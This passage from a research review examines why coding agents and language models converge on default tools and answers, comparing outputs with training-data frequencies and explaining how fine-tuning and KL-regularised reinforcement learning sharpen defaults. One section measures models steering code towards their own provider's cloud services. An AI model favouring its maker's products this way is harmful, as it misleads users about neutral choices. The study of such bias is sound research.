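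The frequency account predicts that agents will agree where public code has a clear leader and disagree where several options are close. All these companies can train on roughly the same public code, but may weight it differently. If 90% of payment tutorials use Stripe and 5% use PayPal, a company would have to give the PayPal tutorials more than 18 times as much weight to reverse the order. If two search tools have 30% and 25%, giving the second just over 1.2 times as much weight is enough.

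The results fit this fairly well. Stripe won about nine in ten payment picks in Armature's study, almost the same as in Ong and Vikati's. The categories where Claude Code and Codex disagreed include search and scheduled tasks, where neither agent had a strong default. But the fit is loose, because none of these studies measured how far the leading tools are ahead in public code. Stripe may also dominate simply because it is a good product with clear documentation.

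Claude Code and Codex also disagreed about which program to use to run JavaScript outside a browser. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of its answers, and Codex did so in 13%. Codex most often chose Node.js (50%), which is much older and surely far more common in public code, so Claude Code's preference for Bun clearly doesn't follow raw frequency. Several of the prompts may have encouraged that preference, since at least one asked whether there was something faster than what the project already had.

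In Armature's sessions, Codex searched the web 94% of the time, Cursor about two-thirds and Claude Code about 30%. An agent that reads current web pages before choosing relies on them as well as on its training. For example, several agents rejected Mailgun, an email service, after reading that its free plan kept data for only one day. So a default measured with web search on may change when a company edits its pricing page, even if the model stays the same.

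Studies can also disagree because researchers label the answers differently. Neon took 66% of the database picks in Armature's study, according to Pinggy, but none of 125 in Amplifying's February data, according to Amplifying's *Neon*. Neon is a hosting service for PostgreSQL, the database that Claude Code chose most often in the February study. Armature counted vendors, while Amplifying recorded PostgreSQL as the tool and treated the host separately, so the two studies could label identical programs differently.

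Even two models from one company can differ. Amplifying compared the most common choices of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 248 prompts that both answered. Their choices matched 95% of the time on whether to use an existing product or write the code, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. When asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine runs, while Opus 4.8 picked it in five and either LaunchDarkly or Statsig in the other four. Differences in public code can't easily explain this, because both models' training data end in the same month.

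The prompt's language can also affect which tools models pick. Amplifying (2026) reports different choices when researchers asked the same questions in English and in Chinese. We would expect this if models favor what is most frequent in contexts like the prompt, since Chinese tutorials presumably recommend a different mix of tools.

### Models and their own providers' services

Some of the sharpest differences between Claude Code and Codex involve products owned by their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and OpenAI bought Statsig, which sells feature flags and related tools. Codex chose Statsig in 27% of its feature-flag answers. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never chose it.

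Amplifying acknowledges that ownership is only one possible explanation. The two agents differed almost as much over Cloudflare Workers, a hosting service that neither company owns, which Codex chose in 49% of answers and Claude Code in 9%. The timing also makes a simple ownership explanation unlikely for Bun. If Opus 4.6's training data end in August 2025, they contain nothing about the purchase of Bun, which took place four months later, although post-training after the purchase could still have favoured Bun.

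Catal and colleagues designed their study to isolate this kind of bias. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as storage or messaging, and checked that several providers offered comparable services. Each scenario had four tasks, and each task came in three forms: a plain description, a program with a gap to fill, and a description followed by documentation of the alternatives. Thirteen models answered each form of each task five times, producing 15,600 programs.

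A simple count wouldn't have been enough. If a Google model uses Google's services half the time, that may only reflect how common those services are in everyone's training data. So the researchers used three models without ties to any of the providers (from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) as a baseline. For S scenarios with equal numbers of answers, the bias of a model is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\left(p_{\text{model},s}-p_{\text{baseline},s}\right)$$

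where p is the share of answers in scenario s that use the services of the model's own provider. If an Amazon model uses Amazon's services in 60% of its answers and the baseline models do so in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

On this measure, the bias towards a model's own provider reached 18.8 points and was statistically significant for six of the ten models with ties. Anthropic's models weren't among the ten, so the result can't settle the question about Bun.

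Subtracting the baseline removes whatever all the models have in common, including the general popularity of a service in public code. The remaining difference must come from something specific to one company, which could simply be extra documentation in its training data. The baseline consists of only three models, so if they happened to use Amazon's services unusually rarely, Amazon's models would look more biased than they are.

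The bias was larger when the models worked as agents. Catal and colleagues had ten of the models write complete ten-file projects, in which four files corresponded to the tasks in the first part of the study. The bias in those four files reached 39.2 points. A likely reason is that the model writes the later files with the first file's imports in its context, so it can repeat an early choice many times.

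To see how far an early choice spreads, the researchers included four files that had no technical need to use the same provider as the first file. In the messaging scenario, these files summarised, screened, translated and stored text. Among projects whose first file used the model's own provider, that provider appeared, in the most extreme case, in 90.3% of the unrelated files.

That percentage probably overstates the effect of the first file, because a model that strongly favours Amazon would use it in many later files regardless of how the project began. A better test would start the project with another provider's code and measure how much of the later bias disappears.

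### Libraries in agents' pull requests

All the projects in these studies were small or new, which leaves more choices to the model's defaults than most professional work does. Pull requests are a useful source of evidence about established software. They are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, and coding agents now write many of them.

Twist and colleagues cite *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) as early evidence that agents in real repositories use a more diverse range of libraries and are disciplined about adding new ones. They suggest that, in established projects, this could reduce the bias towards a few popular libraries.

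Pull requests could use a wider range of libraries even if the models' defaults had not become more diverse. Established projects already use many different libraries, so an agent that kept to whatever each project had would produce a varied total. Researchers could separate the two effects by looking only at changes that add a library new to the project when the request didn't name one. If those additions still concentrated on a few libraries, the defaults would be as narrow as before, and models would just have fewer opportunities to use them.

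## Testing whether the commonest output is the most frequent pattern

The studies of libraries and tools counted what models produce, but not what their training data contain. Other researchers have compared outputs with training data, or come close to doing so, by kind of text, topic or single word. Comparing kinds of text or topics is easier, but only the comparison of single words resembles a choice between Flask and FastAPI.

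### Kinds of text

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied how training data affect the test scores of 92 open base models. Relatively few developers release their full corpora, so the researchers tried to infer what each corpus contained from its model's output. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

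Given only a start token, a base model should begin each kind of document about as often as that kind appears in the corpus, counted by documents rather than tokens. If a corpus consists of 100 web pages with 1,000 tokens each and one book with 100,000 tokens, the book makes up half of the tokens, but the model should start a book only about once in 100 texts.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues used models trained on three public corpora (the Pile, the SmolLM corpus and RefinedWeb). They used the same classifier to sort 5,000 random documents from each corpus, measured some features of style in a larger sample, and calculated how closely the models' outputs followed the corpora.

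| Feature | Correlation between training data and output |
|---|---|
| Share of web pages | 0.92 |
| Share of reference works | 0.83 |
| Share of academic writing | 0.82 |
| Share of code | 0.68 |
| Share of books | 0.37 |
| Frequency of conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Frequency of question words | 0.55 |
| Frequency of numbers | 0.45 |
| Frequency of imperative verbs | 0.44 |
| Length in characters | 0.21 |

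The high values at the top support the weak form of the frequency account, since models that trained on more web pages write more web pages. The result for length could easily be chance, and the result for books is borderline. Books probably make up so few of the documents in these corpora that even thousands of samples contain only a handful.

The correlations don't test the strong form, because a correlation can be perfect even when a pattern's share of the output differs from its share of the training data. Suppose three corpora contain 20%, 50% and 80% code, and the models trained on them write code in 10%, 25% and 40% of their texts. The correlation is exactly 1, but the third model mostly writes something other than code, even though its corpus is mostly code.

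The reported significance levels imply about 28 models, but these are also not fully independent, because they were trained on just three corpora between them and some are different sizes of one family, such as Pythia. Repeated runs of a few paraphrases have the same clustering problem. The correlation for web pages could come largely from the contrast between RefinedWeb, which is made of web pages, and the more varied Pile.

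For code, the categories are too broad to answer the question about tutorials. The classifier looks for code before anything else, and it counts documentation and Stack Overflow-style answers as code. A tutorial and a file from a repository therefore get the same label. (The labels themselves seem reasonable, since a human annotator agreed with 85.8% of them in a check of 258 documents.)

One of the samples Liu and colleagues print is suggestive, though. From only a start token, CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce, generated a short FastAPI server almost identical to the example in FastAPI's introductory documentation, including a shop item with a field called "is_offer". So a base model can produce tutorial code without being prompted for a program. But the researchers chose this sample to illustrate a category, and it doesn't show how often CodeGen uses FastAPI or whether FastAPI was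 the most common framework in its training data.

### Topics after near-empty prompts

Topics are a finer division than kinds of text. When Kwon and Zou gave models near-empty prompts, some models concentrated on their leading topics much more than others did. Programming and mathematics together made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, while literature, Llama's most common topic, made up less than a tenth of its outputs.

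Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because post-training teaches a model to treat any text inside it as a request to answer. To measure the template's effect, they prompted 14 models with "Write a metaphor about time." and sampled each one 50 times with the template and 50 times without. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

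Removing the template doesn't turn an assistant back into a base model, because the weights stay the same. The sampling also slightly favoured common continuations. The software drew each token only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so a topic that usually begins with an unlikely word would appear less often than the model's probabilities imply. About 7% of the outputs broke down into repetition, which Kwon and Zou cut off before labelling the remaining text.

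The topic labels are less of a worry. Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel about 33,000 of the outputs, and all three labellers chose the same topic for 63% of them. Many disagreements were between related topics, such as medicine and biology. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's outputs according to every labeller.

We can't compare these models' outputs with their training data, because the developers don't publish it. Kwon and Zou observe that mathematics and programming are among the five most common topics in all four model families, and suggest that the training data may contain a lot of both. That is a sensible guess, but it depends on the assumption that outputs reflect the training data, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

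Some differences between model families are hard to explain by how often topics appear in public text. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's outputs but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Both companies presumably draw on much the same public web, so it seems unlikely that one corpus has more than 90 times the other's share of religious text. OpenAI may have used an unusual mixture, but post-training seems at least as likely a cause. Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the difficulty of the programming texts, and it rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's. Most of GPT-OSS's difficult texts were algorithm problems like those in university courses, whereas most public code is more mundane. Such problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

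Qwen's exam questions may predate post-training. Liu and colleagues print one start-token sample from the base model Qwen2-72B, a set of multiple-choice questions about the price of cinema tickets. Post-training can't have caused this output, which fits Kwon and Zou's guess that Qwen's training data included many exams, though it is again a single sample.

Even if the topics matched the training data perfectly, we would learn little about how a model handles a particular request. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its outputs, yet Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other models on tests of legal knowledge. A question about a contract makes legal text likely, even if such text is rare after a comma. Researchers could test the frequency account by repeating the experiment on a base model with a published corpus and labeling a random sample of that corpus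 in the same way.

### Single words

The One-Word Census comes closest to a choice between frameworks, because each prompt has many acceptable answers. Parikh tested whether the answers simply follow word frequency, using a published frequency list compiled from several large text collections. For each of the 96 prompts, Parikh pooled the models' answers and checked which word was the most frequent on that list.

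The most common answer was also the most frequent word for only 14 of the 96 prompts. Among vegetables, "potato" occurs about 12,900 times per billion words and "carrot" about 4,200 times, yet 92% of the answers were "carrot" and only 4 of the 828 were "potato". For the prompt "Pick a word.", the models gave 122 different words, and the most common answer, "serendipity", ranks 113th among them by word frequency.

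Parikh also calculated that if a program picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency, the models' most common answer would have a mean share of 12%. Its actual mean share was 63%.

That gap is weaker evidence against the frequency account than the mismatch in order, because a low temperature or post-training can turn a small lead into most of the answers. If the models had started from word frequencies, "potato" would have been three times as likely as "carrot", and sharpening the distribution would have increased its lead. Instead, "carrot" is ahead by about 190 to 1.

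Within a category, more frequent words still tended to appear more often as answers. The rank correlation averaged 0.30 and was positive in 82 of the 95 categories where Parikh reports it. This effect is modest, but the weak form predicts it. The frequency of the most common answer doesn't seem to affect its share of the answers, since the correlation between the two was only 0.08. Parikh concludes that frequency influences which answers are available, and that something else selects among them.

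Parikh argues that two features of the test make it lenient towards word frequency. First, the test considers only words that some model gave. Without that restriction, it would compare "serendipity" with far more frequent words such as "the". Second, the frequency list counts every meaning of a word, so the count for "rose" the flower includes the past tense of "rise".

The second feature can also have the opposite effect. If a single model answered "date" when asked for a fruit, uses of the word in calendars and letters would be counted as references to the fruit. "Date" would then probably rank above "apple", and the category would count as a failure for word frequency even if "apple" were by far the most frequent name for a fruit. Removing such words would probably raise the figure of 14 somewhat. It wouldn't help with "carrot" or "serendipity", which have no common rival of this kind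 among the examples above.

### Whether word frequency is the right count

A more basic objection to the Census's test is that the relevant frequency is conditional, here how often people write "potato" when someone has asked for a vegetable. Most uses of "potato" in a corpus are probably in recipes and menus. Suppose the corpus also contains 500 places where a quiz, a language exercise or a definition gives one example of a vegetable, with "carrot" in 300 of them and "potato" in 40. A model that copies these conditional frequencies perfectly will answer "carrot" most often, even if "potato" is three times as frequent overall.

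The same mistake is easy to make with code. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) counted 21.0 million Python files on GitHub that import NumPy and 3.4 million that import Django, but nobody expects a web server built with NumPy. (Even simple counts like these need checking. The figure for scikit-learn is only about 209,000, less than a twentieth of TensorFlow's, possibly because the search looked for "import sklearn" and programmers usually write "from sklearn" followed by the part they need.)

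The Census therefore refutes the claim that models give the most frequent word, but not the strong form of the frequency account, which concerns frequency among texts that resemble the prompt. For the prompt "Pick a word.", those texts might be party games, magic tricks and lists of people's favourite words, where "serendipity" could well be common.

A plausible story about party games doesn't show whether the output is common in the training data. Three pieces of evidence bear on this indirectly.

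The first comes from psychology studies that ask volunteers to list members of a category, such as trees or vegetables. Each volunteer's first word is a rough guide to what people say when asked for one. Parikh compared these first words with the models' answers for the 14 categories with complete data, counting each model's most frequent answer once. The top answer was the same in 5 of the 14. That is a higher rate than for word frequency, although the categories differ and 14 is a small number. The volunteers were American undergraduates around 2004, and some of their answers reflect that. When asked for a country, 66% named the United States, which the models named in only 2 of 820 answers. A corpus written by people all over the world would presumably have a different distribution of answers.

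Base models provide a second estimate, since they roughly reproduce the conditional frequencies in their corpora. Parikh gave several base models the category prompts as plain questions and compared the probabilities of the leading answers, about six per category. The most common answer across the 105 assistants already had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of the categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% expected by chance. So for most categories, question-and-answer text probably favours the word that assistants give, even where general word frequency doesn't.

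"Serendipity" doesn't fit this pattern, at least in the one model where Parikh could trace it, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its training data. The base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned model did. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, or about one in 5,400. But some of those examples involve an imaginary software tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times.

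This is the closest the Census comes to counting conditional frequency, and the result matches the frequency account's prediction. The word is rare overall but is the most common one in a context that closely resembles the request. Parikh describes the link only as a correlation. Twenty-one examples are very few, and the other 374 or so may also have mattered. Parikh suggests fine-tuning an open base model with and without the examples that contain the word, to test whether those examples cause the default.

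Requests for random numbers give another reason not to look only at the original corpus. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, while the base models were much closer to an even spread. The assistants' default of 7 therefore doesn't come from a large lead for 7 in the base model's own distribution for that request.

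The base model's distribution also depends heavily on how the request begins. In similar random-choice tasks, *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that base-model distributions varied hugely with the text placed before the task. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) made base models produce uniform, assistant-like answers through prompting alone. A researcher counting conditional frequencies therefore has to choose an opening, and with enough freedom could find one that matches almost any default.

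### Searching a corpus

To test this, researchers need a model with open training data and a way to count what follows a given context in that data. The search index Infini-gram counts how often any sequence of words occurs in a very large corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used it to estimate the probability of a word given up to four words before it, and compared these estimates with the predictions of models trained on the same corpus. When a long sequence was too rare, the method used a shorter one.

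Researchers can count which words follow "a vegetable such as", but a four-word context would lose most of the meaning of the web-server request. Longer contexts have sparse counts, a problem Kim and colleagues warn about. To test a whole request, researchers would have to search for texts with the same meaning instead of the same words.

A related tool, OLMoTrace, finds passages in the training data of OLMo models that match phrases in a model's output, which helps show where a phrase could have come from. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to look for the sources of a model's answers to moral questions. However, OLMoTrace searches only for what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how often the corpus contains alternatives the model didn't write. If a model writes a Flask server and OLMoTrace finds 500 matching tutorials, the corpus could still contain 800 similar ones that use FastAPI.

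*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the most thorough comparison of this kind. It counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products occur in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. OLMo models' judgments of how popular these were followed the counts more closely than Wikipedia page views, especially when the models compared two at a time.

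This is good evidence for the weak form, and it uses the actual corpus instead of a guess. But this experiment favors raw frequency, because being mentioned often is part of being popular. Someone who requests a web server wants one that works, and how often people mention Flask is only indirectly related to that. The influence of raw frequency may also fade during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes an early "frequency phase" in which OLMo-2 models use a frequency heuristic for comparisons such as which of two countries has the larger area.

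For code, no published study seems to have compared the libraries a model uses by default with counts from its own training data, although suitable models have been available for years. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), for example, describes three code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and discloses their training data, which totals more than 900 billion tokens.

Researchers have used the first StarCoder's open training data for other purposes. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) compared how much of the data is in each programming language with how well the model writes that language. This comparison concerns skill, and a model can be good at a language it never chooses by default. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched 46 million of the training files, in Python, Java and C or C++, for copies of test problems. A search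 on that scale could also have counted how often each web framework appears. The study of deprecated functions by Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to this test, but it counted code in public repositories, not in the models' own training data.

A direct test would start with a list of choices that a prompt can leave open, such as the web framework, the charting library and the way to store data. For each choice, the researchers would define the comparison texts before running the model. For the web framework, these could be all the Python files and tutorials in the corpus in which a plain description of a server, naming no framework, comes before the first import. The researchers would count the framework imports in these texts, weighting each text by the number of times the model saw it in training. They would then give the base model new descriptions in the same style, sample at temperature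 1, and compare the imports in its output with that count. The count of framework imports across the whole corpus would serve as a rival prediction of the model's output.

Suppose there are 50 choices with about four plausible options each. Guessing would identify the model's default in 12 or 13 of them. If the most frequent option in the comparison texts were the default in 35, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 56% to 81%. Conditional frequency would then be a useful predictor, but there would be evidence against the strong form if, in some of the 15 failures, one option was clearly the most frequent in the corpus and a different one was clearly the most frequent in the model's output. If counts from the whole corpus predicted the defaults equally well, there would be little reason to think that the texts most like a request have special influence.

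## How post-training moves and sharpens the peak

Post-training can make a base model's defaults stronger or replace them.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from example requests with good answers. The argument about copying frequencies therefore still applies, but to the frequencies in these examples. If 90% of the example web servers use Flask, this stage pushes the model towards using Flask 90% of the time, whatever Flask's share of the original corpus. Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can make answers either more or less varied.

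The later stages reward whole answers, and this changes the shares in a different way.

### What a reward does to the shares

In these stages the model writes answers and a scoring system gives each one a number, the reward. The score may come from a reward model, which is a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check such as a test suite. Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective. For a single prompt, it is to find the probabilities π(y) that maximise

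$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets how much that divergence costs.

To find the best π, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

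where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J makes the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so the optimum is π*, where the KL divergence is zero. Under π*, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

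Comparing two answers removes Z altogether. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose again that the starting shares are 50% Flask, 30% FastAPI and 20% Django, and that FastAPI answers get a slightly higher reward than the other two. FastAPI becomes as common as Flask when its reward advantage divided by β equals log(50/30), or about 0.51.

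| FastAPI's reward advantage | Flask | FastAPI | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.51β | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| 1β | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| 2β | 17% | 76% | 7% |

(Rounding makes the row for 0.51β add up to 101%.)

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that setting, FastAPI would need a reward advantage of only slightly more than 0.0005 to become the peak, on a scale where a correct answer might earn 1. They calculate that if two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the better one is more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely at the objective's optimum, though no real training run gets that far.

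GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that, under common settings, even a perfect solution to the training problem puts most of the probability in one place. They conclude that the resulting loss of variety, often called mode collapse, isn't a failure of the training method. Probability concentrates this way when β is small and rewards differ. They say it also tends to do so when all correct answers earn the same reward, but for a different reason. With equal rewards, the formula doesn't change the ratio between two answers, so answers at 50%, 30% and 20% stay there. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize this because a good but rare answer stays rare whatever the value of β. Equal rewards therefore preserve an existing peak in a model's default but don't create one.

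Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, took what seems to be the opposite view, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. Both claims are true, but the proof holds even if that remaining probability is one in 10<sup>43</sup>. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only pushes back against it.

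The tie condition also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for each good but less likely answer by just enough to offset its lower starting probability. In the example, FastAPI would get an extra 0.51β and Django an extra 0.92β, and each framework would end up with a third of the probability. They report that this made language models' answers better and more varied.

### When the reward is a test result

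The table treats each framework as a single answer with one reward, but automatic tests reward individual programs, so a framework's share depends on how often its programs pass. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and β is small, the failing programs almost disappear, and each framework gets a share proportional to its starting share times its pass rate. Suppose 60% of the Flask and Django programs pass, and 90% of the FastAPI programs. The products are 30 for Flask, 27 for FastAPI and 12 for Django, so Flask still leads with 43%, against 39% for FastAPI. To overtake Flask, FastAPI would need a pass rate more than five-thirds as high as Flask's.

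Pass rates can easily differ by that much when an agent works in a restricted environment. Suppose a model initially uses Redis for 80% of its caches and writes its own for the other 20%. If no Redis server is running during training, perhaps 10% of the Redis versions pass, compared with 95% of the home-made ones. The home-made share would then rise to 70%. This may partly explain why newer Claude models write so many of their own caches, though Anthropic hasn't published the rewards it used.

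### When raters prefer the familiar

Human raters can add a bias of their own. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "typicality bias", in which people tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. The paper cites psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

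To put this into the formula, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true usefulness and a bonus for being likely under the base model:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

(They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Substituting this into the optimum turns the bonus into a power:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

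If the answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises the starting shares to the power 1 + α/β. When α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing shares of 50%, 30% and 20% gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. A low temperature has the same effect on a single-token choice, but this sharpening is in the model's weights, so it remains when a user samples at temperature 1.

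Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the effect is almost certainly positive.

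The size of the estimated bias is harder to interpret. Correctness is only part of what makes an answer useful, and clear, well-organised writing may be both more likely and more helpful. If so, some of the estimated bias is a preference for better answers. The experiment also used likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We therefore can't put 0.57 into the exponent to calculate how much a real assistant's defaults should sharpen.

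For code, typicality bias doesn't always favour the base model's default, because the bonus applies to complete texts. If Django's 20% is all one starter file, as in the earlier example, and Flask's 50% is divided evenly among 1,000 programs, then at power 3 that one file outweighs all the Flask programs together by 64,000 to 1. The real effect would be much milder, because human raters surely respond to something vaguer than exact probabilities.

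Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. As Skobelev and colleagues note, a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly will also predict their taste for conventional answers. Many developers now have language models do the rating instead, which introduces other biases. Song cites studies that found these judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. A judge that favours length could move a default from a ten-line Flask server to a fuller FastAPI one, regardless of how often each appears in the corpus.

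### Where in training the shared answers appear

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can check when its defaults form. Parikh ran each Census prompt 20 times on the copy from each stage of several such models. The table shows the share of answers that match the most common answer among the 105 models in the Census. The number in brackets is the entropy, in bits, of the model's own answers.

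| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% (3.19) | 54% (1.35) | 58% (1.15) | 57% (1.09) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% (3.04) | 37% (1.87) | 43% (1.49) | 42% (1.43) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% (3.92) | 22% (2.93) | 19% (2.88) | 18% (3.00) |

Preference optimisation here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one without a separate reward model. In all three series, supervised fine-tuning makes by far the largest difference, but part of that step is just learning to answer the question.

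Token probabilities avoid this problem, and they suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthened answers that already led. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the shared answer ranked first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, while its average share of those candidates' probability grew. (Some of the categories in that 68% could have changed.) "Serendipity" is an exception. The base model never produced it, but it made up 14% of answers after fine-tuning, 7% after preference optimisation and 2% after reinforcement learning. So the later stages can also weaken a default that fine-tuning has created.

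Fortier and colleagues found the same timing with longer answers. They gave 100 open-ended questions to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models and measured how similar in meaning each model's 50 answers to a question were. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar. Largely the same questions drew the most uniform answers at each stage. The comparison doesn't include the base models, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from fine-tuning.

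To find out, they fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested. The fine-tuned model still favoured one image for each of four topics, such as a river for time. The examples contained none of these images, so the preferences must have come from the base model.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the examples and trained again. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Training on food metaphors, which the model had never produced for these topics, didn't make it use them. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about a river in 48% of its answers.

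Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their results don't fully support the second claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Those repetitions made up less than 1% of the examples, although training could pass over each one up to 15 times. A commercial fine-tuning set could easily contain more than seven Flask servers. The experiment also covers only one base model and five topics.

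*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* describes a similar process for requests to choose something at random. Supervised fine-tuning settles on one of the many distributions that the base model produces after different openings, and preference optimisation then concentrates probability on that distribution's existing peaks. All three studies used some of the same published models, and Peter West is an author of both this paper and the one by Fortier and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

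Other work puts the loss of variety later. Parikh cites Mingyi Liu's *The alignment tax* (2026), which attributes the growing similarity of a model's answers to preference optimisation. Murthy, Ullman and Hu's *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair shared a base model, but only one member had been through preference or reinforcement learning. The researchers had each model play many people and asked, for example, which colour each person associated with a word. They measured how much the simulated people differed from one another, beyond the variation in one person's repeated answers. The models with preference or reinforcement learning generally produced less varied groups of people.

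These results can all be true, because the size of each training stage's effect depends on how it is measured. Suppose the shares of three frameworks are 45%, 30% and 25% in a base model, 75%, 15% and 10% after supervised fine-tuning, and 95%, 3% and 2% after preference optimisation. The most common framework's share rises by 30 points and then by 20, so fine-tuning appears to have the larger effect. But the chance that two runs give different answers falls from 64% to 40% and then to 10%, a larger drop during preference optimisation.

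That probably isn't the whole explanation. Parikh also measured how varied each model's own answers were, and the entropies in the table hardly fall after supervised fine-tuning. So preference optimisation does seem to matter little for one-word answers from these models. Training recipes differ, and answer length may also matter. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about which stage narrows a model most.

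### Amplification ratios

Another way to look for the effects of training is to compare how often a feature occurs in a model's output and in its corpus. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, did this in May 2026 for 24 features of style, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". The amplification ratio of a feature f is

$$\mathrm{AR}(f)=\frac{P_{\mathrm{model}}(f)}{P_{\mathrm{corpus}}(f)}$$

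where both rates are per 1,000 words. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the corpus does. Mahapatra generated 1,000 texts from each of 13 models at temperature 0.7. For the corpus rates, he sampled 100,000 documents from OLMo's training data for the OLMo models and from the Pile for all the others, including commercial models whose real corpora are secret.

On average, the models used headers 169 times as often as the corpus and "in conclusion" 50 times as often, but semicolons only 3% as often. If models reproduced the overall frequencies in their training data, these ratios would all be close to 1.

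But most of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of text. Suppose explanatory articles have 20 headers per 1,000 words and the whole corpus has 0.2. A model that writes explanatory articles with the usual number of headers would have a ratio of 100. Mahapatra calls this context shift and considers it the main source of the extreme ratios. He adds that a header makes further headers more likely, so the effect builds up within a text. To show that training distorted the frequencies, one would have to divide the model's rate by the rate in texts of the same kind.

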